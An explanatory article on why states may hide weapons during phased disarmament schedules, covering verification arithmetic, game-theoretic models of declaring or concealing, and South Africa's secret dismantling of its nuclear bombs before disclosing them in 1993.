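# Incentives to conceal during phased disclosure and disarmament schedules

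## What a phased schedule is and why a party might hide part of its stock

Disarmament agreements usually run on a phased schedule, an agreed order of steps in which a party declares its weapons, opens them to inspection and gives them up, with a date or condition for each step. States have applied such schedules to missiles, tanks, chemical weapons and nuclear programmes, and recent proposals would extend them to AI chips and models. The schedule depends on the party honestly reporting what it owns at the start, but a party can have several reasons to leave something out. The order of the steps, the length of the deadlines and the timing of the reward all affect whether it gains by doing so.

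### An invented schedule

Suppose a state owns 100 missiles and is under economic sanctions because of them. It agrees with the sanctioning states to give the missiles up. Within 30 days of signing, it must report how many it has and where they are. Inspectors visit every reported site by day 90. The state then destroys the missiles in three equal batches, on days 180, 270 and 360, while inspectors watch. The sanctioning states lift the sanctions once the last batch is destroyed.

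A party must report what it holds within the first 30 days, called the declaration window. This report is the baseline declaration. *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 Nuclear Threat Initiative report, uses the term for an opening statement of quantities that later information can be compared with. The agreement also needs a count date, the day whose holdings the party must report, which here is the day of signature. A state that sells ten missiles abroad the evening before signing can therefore truthfully leave them off its list.

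Now suppose the state sells nothing, keeps ten missiles in a cave and reports 90. On day 30 the hidden ten are a tenth of its force. After it destroys the first 30, they are ten out of 70, or 14 per cent. After the next 30 they are a quarter. On day 360, when the sanctions end, they are the whole force. The Nuclear Threat Initiative group writes this bookkeeping as an equation, in which $t_0$ is the start and $t$ any later time:

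$N_{total}(t) = N_{declared}(t_0) - N_{dismantled}(t) + N_{undeclared}(t_0) + N_{clandestine}(t)$

The last term is the number of weapons the state has secretly made since the start. Inspectors who watch the destruction learn about only the first two of the four terms. The group still thinks watching is worthwhile, because a state that later admits to a hidden stock will already have a reliable account of the rest.

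### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is as described, and complete if nothing reportable is missing. This distinction comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a conversation among former inspectors published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, one of them recalls a long argument in the office of Hans Blix, then the agency's head, over whether correctness implied completeness. They decided that it did not; correctness meant only that "if they said they had it, then they did".

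The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had concentrated on material at declared sites until it discovered undeclared material in states that had promised to report everything. In 1993 it began a programme to improve its checks on whether states' declarations were complete (IAEA, 2022). Its governing board endorsed the aim of checking both declared material and completeness in 1995 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2021).

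Correctness is the easier property to check because a list gives inspectors somewhere to go. They need not even open every crate. Fetter (2003), in *Stockpile declarations*, a chapter on nuclear stocks, gives the arithmetic. If a fraction $F$ of the listed items is false and inspectors pick $n$ of them at random from a large stock, the chance of catching at least one false item is

$P = 1 - (1 - F)^n$

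If one item in ten is false, a random sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one false item, and a sample of 30 has a 96 per cent chance. The chance is slightly higher for smaller stocks. If nine of the invented state's 90 listed missiles were dummies standing in for real ones it had kept, a random sample of 20 would have about a 91 per cent chance of including at least one dummy.

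None of this helps inspectors find the ten missiles in the cave. They could take apart all 90 missiles on the list and learn nothing about the other ten, because the list gives no location for a missile that was left off it. The other side could request a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a place that the declarer did not list or that has come under suspicion. But inspectors need some reason to choose one place over another, and Fetter points out that a competent plan for hiding warheads "would provide few clues about where to look".

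Clues to hidden stock can come from several sources. Inspectors at known sites can count, measure and ask questions, and they sometimes find a document or container that belongs somewhere else. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes national technical means as the satellites, radars and electronic surveillance that a state operates from outside the other's territory. These can detect construction or movement that the declaration does not explain. Records of production, purchase and destruction let inspectors work out how much stock there should be. Defectors can name an undeclared site, though they may be mistaken or have their own motives.

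Records are the most useful way to check that a declaration is complete. Comparing them with declared holdings, which is called reconciliation, can expose a gap even when inspectors don't know where the missing items are. If the factory logs list 100 missiles and the declaration lists 90, inspectors can ask about the other ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative group suggests reconciling by serial number, with inspectors asking to see any weapon that appears in the production log but not in any record of dismantlement or testing. Laboratories can date the log's paper and ink. A forger also has to keep a false account consistent across factory logs, shipping papers, waste, old intelligence and the memories of staff.

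Even honest records of bulk material often fail to balance. Fetter gives the American plutonium stock as an example. Estimated additions of 111.4 tonnes less removals of 9.1 tonnes should have left 102.3 tonnes, but the best estimate of the actual stock was 99.5. Nothing suggests that anyone lost or stole the other 2.8 tonnes; measurement error, poor record-keeping and wrong estimates of production and waste probably account for nearly all of it. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb, so the discrepancy equals 350 such amounts. A dishonest state could hide a good deal of plutonium within a margin like that. Missiles are easier to account for because they can be counted individually, and tags help further. If every declared missile carries a tag, a single untagged one found anywhere proves a violation.

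No treaty is fully verifiable, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the 1970s American officials settled for high confidence that they would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, ten hidden missiles might be tolerable on day 30, when the state openly has 90 others, but intolerable on day 360.

### Four motives for hiding

The most obvious reason to hide part of a stock is to keep it. A state may want ten missiles as a hedge against a neighbour, or as a core from which to rebuild. To hide them, it may have to build or alter facilities, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it could end up with less confidence in the weapons' military value. These drawbacks vary with the item. Fetter observes that a state could store nuclear warheads with a 30-year supply of tritium, a gas that many warheads need and that decays over time,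 so it would not have to go near a tritium plant that the other side might be watching.

A state may also fear exposure, because an accurate list of missiles and their locations is also a target list. The harm that a declarer expects from this use of its information is its exposure cost. Fetter regards this as serious for any state whose forces could not survive a first strike, and would let such a state delay declaring locations until it has forces that could survive one. Even a bare total can be dangerous. If an adversary has located 100 missiles but fears that there are 50 more, an honest declaration of 100 removes that fear, and with it much of the reason not to attack. A state might therefore leave missiles off the list in the early stages even if it intends to give them up in the end.

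Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on this problem. They argue that states avoid arms control because the access inspectors need to detect cheating can also shift the military balance. They reject the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, because a state could in principle admit enough inspectors to make cheating visible. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, but not so much that the monitoring side does better by breaking the deal and using what it has learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, and then no deal is possible.

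A party may also hide things to avoid punishment for past conduct. If owning the missiles broke an earlier promise, or if an earlier declaration was false, then a truthful report on day 30 admits the violation. Whether the party reports truthfully depends on assurance, its reason to believe that honest disclosure will bring the promised reward and not further punishment. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* states the promise simply as "if you comply, I will not harm you". Such a promise is hard to make convincingly. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, argues that the steps that make a threat more severe and more credible also make the accompanying promise harder to believe. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes an acute case in Iraq, where both further revelations and continued denial made an end to sanctions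 unlikely.

The remaining motive is to protect secrets at the same site that the agreement does not cover. Exposure cost, by contrast, comes from the declared weapons themselves. An inspector counting missiles may also see how the air defences work or who guards the head of state. According to Coe and Vaynman, Britain resisted the inspections that broad arms limits would have needed between the world wars because it feared they would reveal weaknesses in its forces. *When the world's at stake*, a War on the Rocks article on verifying agreements about AI, gives this problem as the first of its three warnings.

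Engineers have partly addressed this problem with devices that measure an object behind an information barrier and display only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is what the declarer claims. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative group reported that, as of 2014, no inspecting side had managed to confirm that such a device was still trustworthy after the device had measured a classified item.

These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because any of them can lead a state to refuse access. The Nuclear Threat Initiative group treats a lack of cooperation as a possible sign of hidden items. That is reasonable where access would do the inspected state little harm. Where access is dangerous, refusal is much weaker evidence, because a state with nothing left to declare may also refuse. Not knowing the motive also makes it harder to choose a remedy. More intrusive inspections may deter a state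 that wants to keep ten missiles, but they give a state that fears attack another reason to keep inspectors out.

### Hiding assets and hiding evidence

In another version of the example, the state secretly blew up ten of its 100 missiles a year before signature, with no outside witnesses, and burned the paperwork. On day 30 it reports 90 missiles, and this declaration is both correct and complete. But if the inspectors obtain the factory's production figures from a supplier or a defector and compare them with the declaration, they will find ten missiles unaccounted for, just as they would if the missiles were in the cave. To account for them, the state would need to prove that it destroyed them, but it deliberately left no evidence.

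Some states also conceal evidence of weapons they have already destroyed, such as production logs, the order to destroy the weapons, or the names of the engineers. Hiding this evidence brings no military advantage. The state more likely wants to avoid punishment, because the evidence would show that the weapons once existed and that earlier denials were false. Iraq is the best-known case. *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar summary, records that the regime secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991 but that its officials kept acting as though they had something to hide.

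The two kinds of hiding also differ in how easily a state can undo them. A state that has hidden missiles can pretend to find them on day 200 and hand them over, with some embarrassment. A state that has burned its records may be unable to replace them, and if the sanctions end only when inspectors have accounted for every missile, it may never be able to meet that condition. Some items belong to both categories. A set of blueprints, for example, proves that a programme existed and would also help to restart it.

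### Why the steps are spread out

Much of this trouble would disappear if the state declared everything in full detail on the first day and let inspectors check it all. The Nuclear Threat Initiative group says this would work best, and offers narrower first declarations as a fallback for reluctant states. Fetter prefers to begin gradually. In his scheme for nuclear stocks, states first exchange totals, then numbers by type and status, then numbers at each facility, and finally a list of every item, moving on as stockpiles shrink and confidence grows. He also describes a compromise called a sealed declaration, in which the state hands over the full list at the start in encrypted form and releases the keys part by part.

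Neither side wants to give up everything first, and this simpler problem underlies the caution about information. A state that destroyed all its missiles on day one would have no leverage left to make the other side keep its word. The other side would have the same problem if it lifted all the sanctions on day one. Coe and Vaynman consider a deal viable only if each party expects at least as much from keeping it as from breaking it. Smaller steps make this condition easier to meet because each side risks less at any one moment and can stop if the other does.

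The hypothetical schedule distributes risk poorly because the state destroys its declared missiles in thirds but gets sanctions relief only at the end. Just before the sanctions are lifted, it has destroyed every missile it declared and received nothing. The ten missiles hidden in a cave are partly insurance against the sanctions never being lifted. If the other side lifted a third of the sanctions after each round of destruction, the state would have less to insure against. But the sanctioning states would then reach day 360 with only a third of their leverage left, and they might need it to press the state about hidden missiles.

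## Game-theoretic models of the choice to declare or hide

The hypothetical state with 100 missiles has until day 30 to decide whether to put the last ten on its list. Game theorists analyse this kind of choice by giving each outcome a value, estimating how likely it is, and comparing the average value of declaring with that of hiding. Nobody has measured these values for a real government, so the ones below only illustrate which way a change in the schedule pushes the decision.

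### A rule for one inspection

Let $V$ be the value to the state of keeping its ten missiles, $R$ the reward for disarming (the end of sanctions), and $F$ the penalty if inspectors find the cave, which they do with probability $p$. If they find it, the state loses the missiles and the reward and also incurs the penalty. If the state declares the missiles, the other side uses the information against it with probability $q$, causing it a loss $E$.

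Declaring therefore pays $R - qE$ on average, and hiding pays

$(1-p)(V+R) - pF$

A little rearranging shows that declaring is at least as good as hiding when

$p \ge \dfrac{V+qE}{V+R+F}$

The numerator is what the state gains by hiding, which is keeping the missiles and avoiding the danger of exposure. The denominator is the difference in payoff between hiding successfully and getting caught. With $V=4$, $R=6$, $F=6$, $E=10$ and $q=0.2$, the threshold is 6/16, so the state declares if it thinks inspectors have at least a 37.5% chance of finding the cave.

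Fear of attack accounts for a third of that figure. If the other side could do nothing with the information, $E$ would be zero and a detection chance of 0.25 would be enough. If $q$ doubled to 0.4, the required chance would be 0.5. So a government that can't improve its inspectors' searches can still make hiding less attractive by making disclosure safer.

The rule treats the ten missiles as a block, though the state could declare only five. It assumes that the state roughly knows $p$, when leaders may badly misjudge how much the other side knows. It also starts from a state that has already signed. Honesty yields a payoff of 4 with these values, and a state that would rather keep its arsenal and live with the sanctions will not join, however good the inspectors are.

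### Three inspections and the date of the reward

If inspectors visit three times, with a 0.2 chance of finding the cave on each visit, the chance that they miss it every time is $0.8^3 = 0.512$, so the overall chance of detection is 0.488. Declaring is still worth 4. The value of hiding depends on when the other side lifts the sanctions, because a state caught in the second round keeps any relief it has already received.

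| When the other side lifts the sanctions | What hiding pays | Overall chance of detection needed to make honesty pay |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.12 | 0.60 |
| In thirds, one after each clean round | 3.02 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | 2.19 | 0.375 |

If the sanctions end on the first day, the state keeps the reward $R$ whatever happens next, and the payoff from hiding is $6 + 0.512 \times 4 - 0.488 \times 6 = 5.12$. The reward then no longer affects the choice between declaring and hiding, and the threshold becomes $(V+qE)/(V+F)$, which is 0.6 for any value of $R$.

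If relief comes in three equal parts, the hider collects 2 with probability 0.8, another 2 with probability 0.64 and the last 2 with probability 0.512. Adding the value of the missiles and subtracting the penalty as before gives hiding an expected payoff of 3.02. If all the relief comes after the third round, a hider that fails any inspection gets none of it, and the expected payoff falls to 2.19.

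These results assume that each inspection has an independent chance of detecting concealment. If the second and third inspections search the same places as the first with the same information, the overall chance of detection stays at 0.2, and the payoff from hiding is 6.8 even when the reward comes last. Three inspections deter more than one only if the later ones search new places or use new information.

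### Doubts about the reward

On these figures the sanctioning side should hold back the whole reward until the end, provided the state expects to receive it. Suppose instead that the state puts the chance of receiving it at $a$, whether it is honest or has hidden something and passed every inspection. Honesty is then worth $6a - 2$, and hiding is worth $0.512(4+6a) - 2.928 = 3.072a - 0.88$. Honesty is better only if $a$ is at least about 0.38.

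The general condition is

$p \ge \dfrac{V+qE}{V+aR+F}$

As $a$ falls towards zero, the threshold rises to 0.6, the same value as when sanctions ended on the first day. A reward the state doesn't expect to receive deters hiding no better than one it already has, so delaying the reward helps only if the state believes it will come.

Paying relief in three equal instalments can encourage a state to declare, but it also lets a state that hides collect the early payments. If the state gives each instalment the same chance $a$ of arriving, it will declare honestly only if $a$ is at least about 0.53. Instalments help only if the state finds them more credible than a single later payment. For example, it might give a promise of total relief next year a 0.3 chance of being kept, but give each of a series of small payments, the first due in weeks, a 0.6 chance. With these numbers, it would hide under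 the first arrangement and declare under the second.

### Announcing inspections in advance

So far $p$ has been fixed, but the inspecting side partly chooses it. Inspections cost money and strain goodwill, so an inspector who is sure that the state is complying has little reason to inspect. If the state expects that, it has a reason to cheat.

*Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) compares two games between an inspector and a party that may violate an agreement. In the first, the inspector decides whether to inspect at the same moment as the other party decides whether to violate. This game has three possible equilibria (pairs of strategies that neither side would gain by changing alone), and none involves certain compliance. In the second, the inspector first announces a strategy and commits to it. The inspector can then deter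 violation with certainty, and both sides generally end up better off than when they choose simultaneously.

This works only if inspections are good enough at finding violations. Suppose a visit has a 0.5 chance of finding the cave. To reach the earlier threshold of 0.375, the inspector must promise to visit with a probability of at least 0.75. If a visit has only a 0.3 chance of finding it, even a fully credible promise to inspect every time falls short.

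The inspector's promise to visit has to be binding, because once the announcement has deterred the state from concealment, the visit looks like a waste and the inspector will be tempted to skip it. A treaty that fixes the number of visits and pays for them in advance removes much of that temptation. *Inspection Games*, a survey chapter in a handbook of game theory, calls this kind of commitment "leadership" and finds that it fits inspection problems naturally.

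A phased schedule spreads a limited number of inspections over many months. The mathematician Bernhard von Stengel has solved a game of this kind, in which the inspector does not learn what happened in periods without an inspection. The inspector can still induce legal behaviour by committing to a randomised strategy, but only "as long as inspections remain". The invented state's agreement ends on day 360. If the right to inspect ends with it, the ten missiles are safe from inspection from day 361, which is an argument for letting inspection rights outlast the final payment.

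In Kilgour and Brams's games, one side decides once whether to inspect, and the other decides once whether to comply. The games therefore include no sequence of declarations and no reward whose timing could vary.

### How much openness a deal can bear

In the simple rule, $p$ and $q$ are separate numbers, but in practice an inspector who is more likely to find the cave is also more likely to notice where the air defences are weak. Suppose that modest inspections give a $p$ of 0.35 and a $q$ of 0.2. The state hides because $p$ is below the threshold of 0.375. If the other side then insists on wider access, and both $p$ and $q$ rise to 0.5, the threshold rises to 9/16, or about 0.56, and the state still hides. Perfect inspections would always make hiding a mistake, but if they also made attack certain, the state's payoff from honesty would be $6 - 10 = -4$ and it would never have signed.

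Coe and Vaynman build their theory of why arms control is rare on this connection. In their model one side might arm and the other might respond with an attack or an arms build-up of its own. In each period the arming side decides whether to admit monitors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. An investment costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the monitoring side detects the attempt with probability $\tau$, which is higher when the country is open. In slightly simplified notation, the arming side will keep to a deal only if

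$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G - k$

Here $S$ is the surplus the two sides create by avoiding an arms race or a war, $G$ is what the arming side gains by acquiring the weapons compared with being caught, and $\delta$ is the weight the arming side puts on the next period. The left-hand side is the most the monitoring side can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that it will learn of the cheating and withdraw the offer. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

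This sets a minimum level of openness, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the more the monitoring side learns, the better it would do in a war and the more tempted it is to exploit what it knows. If what it could get by doing so and what the arming side could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm add up to more than the two sides have to divide, no division can keep both in the deal.

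Suppose openness is measured from 0 to 1, and inspectors need at least 0.4 to deter cheating, while the host can safely allow at most 0.6. Any level in between supports an agreement. If the weapons are then moved onto bases that also house the head of state's bodyguards, the most the host can safely allow falls to 0.3, and no level is acceptable to both sides. At 0.35, for example, inspectors see too little to deter cheating but already too much for the host's safety.

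One counterintuitive result is that if openness had no military side effects, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, a side that cheated would do no better than with no deal, and a deal would save both sides the cost of the arms race.

The floor and the ceiling both depend on what the agreement covers. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is small, quick and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases. They also point out that holding a technically proficient state to 100 nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few extra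 weapons matter less when it already has 100. A schedule that reduces a state's arsenal from 100 weapons to zero therefore needs closer monitoring as the arsenal shrinks.

States can limit some weapons without inspectors. Between the world wars, the great powers limited capital ships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in which they find the trade-off account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries.

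How much monitoring a state asks for also depends on what it thinks of the other side. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and asks why some provide for intrusive inspections while others rely on self-reporting. She attributes the difference to uncertainty, often caused by political upheaval in the rival state. It leads governments that had trusted each other to hedge by writing down limits with light reporting. Governments that had expected only cheating see a chance of cooperation and take the risk, but insist on heavy monitoring. A demand for intrusive inspections may therefore be a sign that relations are improving, though the state that has to admit the inspectors is unlikely to see it that way.

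Coe and Vaynman's model simplifies in ways that matter for hidden stocks. Monitoring costs nothing and never raises a false alarm, so an honest state is never punished by mistake. Arming and openness are each all or nothing. More important, everyone learns immediately when a secret programme succeeds. The model describes a state that might start making weapons, and it applies less easily to one that already has ten missiles in a cave and could keep them there for years without anyone finding out.

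### Why a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspectors

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, show that a state with no weapons may refuse to let inspectors confirm that it has none, even if the inspectors never make a mistake and cost almost nothing.

The game has a big power and a small one. The small power starts without advanced weapons and can pay for a programme to develop them, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that attacks regardless, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed. The small power does not know which type it faces. The big power does not know whether the small power is "crazy", the model's term for one that might share its weapons with terrorists, but the chance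 of this is small.

An unarmed state that may face an opportunistic rival invites attack if it lets inspectors confirm that it has no weapons. If it refuses inspections, the rival remains unsure, and some opportunists will hold back. Baliga and Sjöström borrow the phrase "deterrence by doubt" for this, and their leading example is Iraq in the late 1990s.

Weapons and doubt about who has them are substitutes. To illustrate with numbers again, suppose the small power loses 10 if it is attacked, but weapons would reduce that loss by 8. A weapons programme costs 2 and succeeds half the time. If everyone can see who is armed, suppose the big power attacks an unarmed state with probability 0.6 and an armed one with probability 0.08. The unarmed state then expects to lose 6 and the armed one only 0.16. The programme reduces the state's expected loss by 2.92 on average, well above its cost, so the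 state pays for it. If nobody can see who is armed, the chance of attack is the same either way, say 0.5. Weapons then help only if an attack happens, so the programme reduces the expected loss by just $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 8 = 2$. This equals its cost, so the state is indifferent, and in the model it arms only some of the time.

Forcing inspections on the small power can cause the proliferation they were meant to prevent. If a weapons programme is expensive enough, every type of big power is better off not knowing whether the small power is armed, but when the programme is cheaper, opportunists would rather know. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which the big power sends either a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. Intermediate opportunists send the tough message and accept a greater risk that the small power will arm. Hawks and doves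 both send the conciliatory message, because they have already decided what to do and want only to keep the small power from arming.

In this model, a small power whose weapons programme has succeeded hides the result, because a state that reveals its weapons may look like the "crazy" type and be attacked for that reason. In simpler models it would reveal them, and silence would then show that a state was unarmed. Here, silence protects both armed and unarmed states, although opportunists occasionally attack an armed state in the mistaken belief that it is unarmed.

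It is unclear how often real governments are in this position. Most states have joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections, and powers that want to stop proliferation rarely encourage others to stay ambiguous. The model also has no reward for disclosure and no stages. The small power begins with nothing to surrender, and the big power cannot commit to not attacking. If the big power could credibly promise not to attack, ambiguity would lose much of its value.

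In a signalling model of nuclear inspections, a state chooses how far to cooperate and loses secrecy when inspections work. Cheats and honest states behave differently in the model only under narrow conditions, when proliferation is likely and the punishment is moderate. Otherwise, inspectors can learn little about what a state has from whether it cooperates. The conditions are probably this narrow because a very harsh punishment drives cheats to imitate honest states, and a very mild one gives honest states no reason to accept the intrusion. If few states are thought likely to cheat, a refusal raises little suspicion, so honest states can refuse as well.

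### Disarming in steps

The models above cover only one side's weapons. When both sides have something to give up, the order of the steps can determine whether they disarm. *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies this with two players who take turns permanently giving up options, then play a game with the options that remain.

One example extends the prisoner's dilemma. Each side can cooperate, defect or take a painful option that is bad for both. If both keep all three options, both defect and get a payoff of 1 each. If one side gives up the ability to defect, its rival still wants to defect, but the first side's best reply is now the painful option, and both would get 0.5. So the rival gives up defecting too. Cooperation is then the best choice for each side, and both get 3.

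For the sequence to hold, the player whose turn it is must never be able to guarantee itself more by stopping than it will get at the end. Deng and Conitzer call the amount a player can guarantee itself its security level. They prove that deciding whether a given outcome is reachable is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But if players can give up options by degrees instead of all at once, they can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its starting security level.

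In *Disarmament Games with Resources*, Deng and Conitzer (2018) apply the idea to weapons. Suppose each side has one weapon, and using it raises the user's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2. If both use theirs, each ends up with −1. If one side scraps its weapon, the other will keep its own and take the gain. But the two sides can instead take turns halving their weapons. After the first cut, the side that moved gets −1.5 if the process stops there. Once the other side matches the cut, both get −0.5. The next cut exposes the first mover to −0.75 and the one after that to −0.375, and both sides' payoffs approach zero. The incentive to continue is weak, however, because the second mover's payoff is already exactly 0 each time its turn comes, so it would do as well to stop.

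If both sides know which step is the last, whoever moves last has no reason to make the final cut. The other side can foresee this, so it has no reason to make the cut before that, and the same reasoning carries back to the first step. Deng and Conitzer propose a public coin toss after each step, with a small chance of ending the process, so that no player ever knows that its current step is the last. In their version of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a 10 per cent chance of stopping lets each side reduce its limit on defecting to about 37 per cent of the previous level at each step, but no further. Real schedules instead set the final date in the treaty, and usually depend on a reward at the end to keep both sides complying.

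In another of their examples, each side has an ordinary weapon and a purely punitive one, which hurts the opponent without benefiting its user. The first side gives up its ordinary weapon, then the second gives up both of its weapons, and finally the first gives up its punitive one. Until that last step, the threat of punishment gives the second side a reason to disarm. A declared weapon scheduled to go last can therefore serve as insurance. The ten missiles hidden in the cave cannot, because a threat doesn't deter an opponent who doesn't know about it. A schedule that let the invented state keep ten declared missiles until the sanctions were lifted would remove one of its reasons for hiding them.

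All of this assumes that each side sees what the other has given up. In the halving example, if both sides appear to have cut their weapons to one eighth but one secretly keeps an extra quarter, the hider ends up at +0.125 and its partner at −0.625, instead of −0.125 each. The partner has been checking its security level against the wrong numbers. Deng and Conitzer list imperfect observation and possible rearmament as topics for future research.

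In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) revisit disarmament as a promise not to take certain actions, and require only that others can detect a breach by watching the game. They suggest that reputation or the courts could enforce such promises. This may be enough for two companies with a contract. But a hidden missile that is detected only when it is fired also satisfies the definition, and detection at that point does little to protect the victim.

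### Threats that weaken promises

So far, the chance $a$ that the sanctioning side keeps its word has been fixed. But that side can influence $a$, and may lower it by trying to look tough. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls this conflict between threat and promise the assurance dilemma.

Most accounts of coercion end when the target gives in. Pauly adds a move in which the coercer again chooses whether to punish. A target that expects punishment either way has no reason to give in, however frightening the threat. Estimates of the success rate of American threats include 18, 29 and 31 per cent, and Pauly argues that a lack of credible assurance explains many failures that others attribute to weak threats.

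The declare-or-hide rule can take this in. Suppose that with probability $1-a$ the other side breaks its promise, withholds the reward and imposes the penalty $F$ on a state that it has not caught hiding anything. The threshold becomes

$p \ge \dfrac{V+qE}{V+a(R+F)}$

Now $a$ multiplies the penalty as well as the reward, because a penalty deters hiding only to the extent that honest states escape it. With three inspections and the earlier values, a state will declare honestly only if $a$ is at least about 0.69. When a broken promise meant only losing the reward, 0.38 was enough.

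Suppose the sanctioning side doubles the penalty to 12. If the state still trusts the promise completely, the threshold falls from 0.375 to 0.27, making the state less likely to hide. If the harsher penalty instead cuts $a$ to 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.46 and the state is more likely to hide. The two effects cancel out when $a$ is two thirds. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a harsher penalty can encourage hiding even when no one doubts that the coercer would impose it.

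Pauly gives several reasons why a target might expect punishment even if it complies. The coercer may be insincere and use negotiations as cover for an attack it has already decided on. It may have attached the same sanctions to several demands, so that meeting one brings no relief. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze 6 billion dollars of Iranian oil revenue in return for five detainees. Iran released them, but after Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel that October, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the money again. A coercer may also be unable to control its own legislature or allies. A legislature can refuse to lift sanctions that the president has promised to lift, and an ally with larger demands can attack on its own.

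The remaining reason, and the one most directly relevant to declarations, is that a concession can reveal something new, and the coercer may react by raising its demands or concluding that the target is a liar. Even a sincere coercer cannot rule this out, because it does not know how it will react to facts it has yet to learn. In the invented case, an honest declaration of ten missiles that nobody suspected might persuade the sanctioning states that there must be twenty more.

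Pauly proposes a remedy for each of these problems. The coercer can tie each demand to its own punishment, so that a partial concession earns partial relief. It can keep potential spoilers out of the bargaining or bring them under control. It can also share what it already knows, so that the target can admit to it without revealing anything new. The first remedy fits a phased schedule well because it rewards each step separately.

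Telling a state what the other side already knows about its weapons reassures it on those points, but also reveals what the other side doesn't know. A state that learns that inspectors know of 94 missiles may declare only 94 and hide any others. Governments negotiating disarmament therefore have some reason to withhold part of what they know, which makes an honest state more afraid of the consequences of its declaration.

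Pauly's theory explains when a target gives in at all, but not how much it should share, so he counts a partial concession as a success. If a state hands over 90 missiles and keeps 10, the coercion has worked in his terms because the state changed its behaviour under pressure, even though its declaration is incomplete.

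## South Africa: weapons dismantled first and disclosed later, 1989–1993

South Africa gave up all its nuclear weapons, but for more than three years it hid that it had ever built them. It had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when its new president, F. W. de Klerk, decided to end the programme in November 1989. De Klerk hoped to end the country's isolation by dismantling apartheid and the arsenal, then joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The bombs had also lost much of their military purpose once Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola. Pauly's chapter *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* adds that white leaders did not want a Black-majority government to inherit the bombs.

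South Africa chose the order of the steps itself, and no outside government set the timetable. Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk orders the dismantling in writing |
| July 1990 | Engineers start to take the first bomb apart |
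| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 6 September 1991 | The last weapons uranium returns to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
| 16 September 1991 | The safeguards agreement with the IAEA takes effect |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa submits its initial report on nuclear material |
| 17–23 March 1993 | Officials destroy the programme's documents |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the bombs |

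### What the order of steps allowed

The bombs contained highly enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 is far above the natural 0.7 per cent. Armscor, the state arms company that built most of the bombs, melted down the cores and sent the metal back to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which had produced it. The transfer ended eight weeks after South Africa joined the NPT and ten days before the safeguards agreement gave the IAEA the right to inspect all the country's nuclear material. Stumpf (1995), who headed the corporation and chaired the committee that ran the dismantling, recalled that the work was essentially complete by the end of June 1991. The bombs therefore probably no longer existed when South Africa joined the treaty, although Armscor still held some of their uranium.

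South Africa's initial report was its baseline declaration and covered the nuclear material it held as of 30 September 1991. The report had to state how much material there was and where, but not what it had been for. South Africa declared several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and did not mention weapons. The declaration could be correct and complete under the agreement even though it left out the whole history of the arsenal.

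The report also omitted Armscor's bomb factory, known as the Circle. Workers had decontaminated it before 16 September and moved its uranium-casting equipment to the corporation, so the factory no longer held any nuclear material to declare.

South Africa could hardly have joined the treaty as a state without nuclear weapons while it still owned six, but it could have invited inspectors to watch the dismantling in 1990. The government instead classified the work as top secret, and Pauly found documents showing that it planned from the start to deny having built weapons. By November 1989, officials of the corporation had concluded that even three years of cleaning would not remove every trace of enriched uranium from the plant that made it. Since inspectors were bound to find evidence of the enrichment but might miss the weapons work, the officials proposed to admit the enrichment, destroy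 some records and never admit the bombs. They estimated that this would take 12 to 18 months, and de Klerk accepted the plan. In a February 1990 document, the corporation described the aim of the cleaning as making it credible that South Africa "did not undertake the final step of manufacturing nuclear weapons".

### Why officials kept quiet

Silence gave South Africa no military advantage, since the bombs no longer existed. It had not broken the NPT by building them, because it had not yet joined, and De Klerk later said that the treaty did not oblige him to tell anyone. Officials still feared punishment. They had watched inspectors in Iraq destroy enrichment equipment, and Pauly quotes Stumpf's recollection that newspapers would have seen "another Iraq, another Saddam Hussein". The country's political turmoil also made an admission difficult at home.

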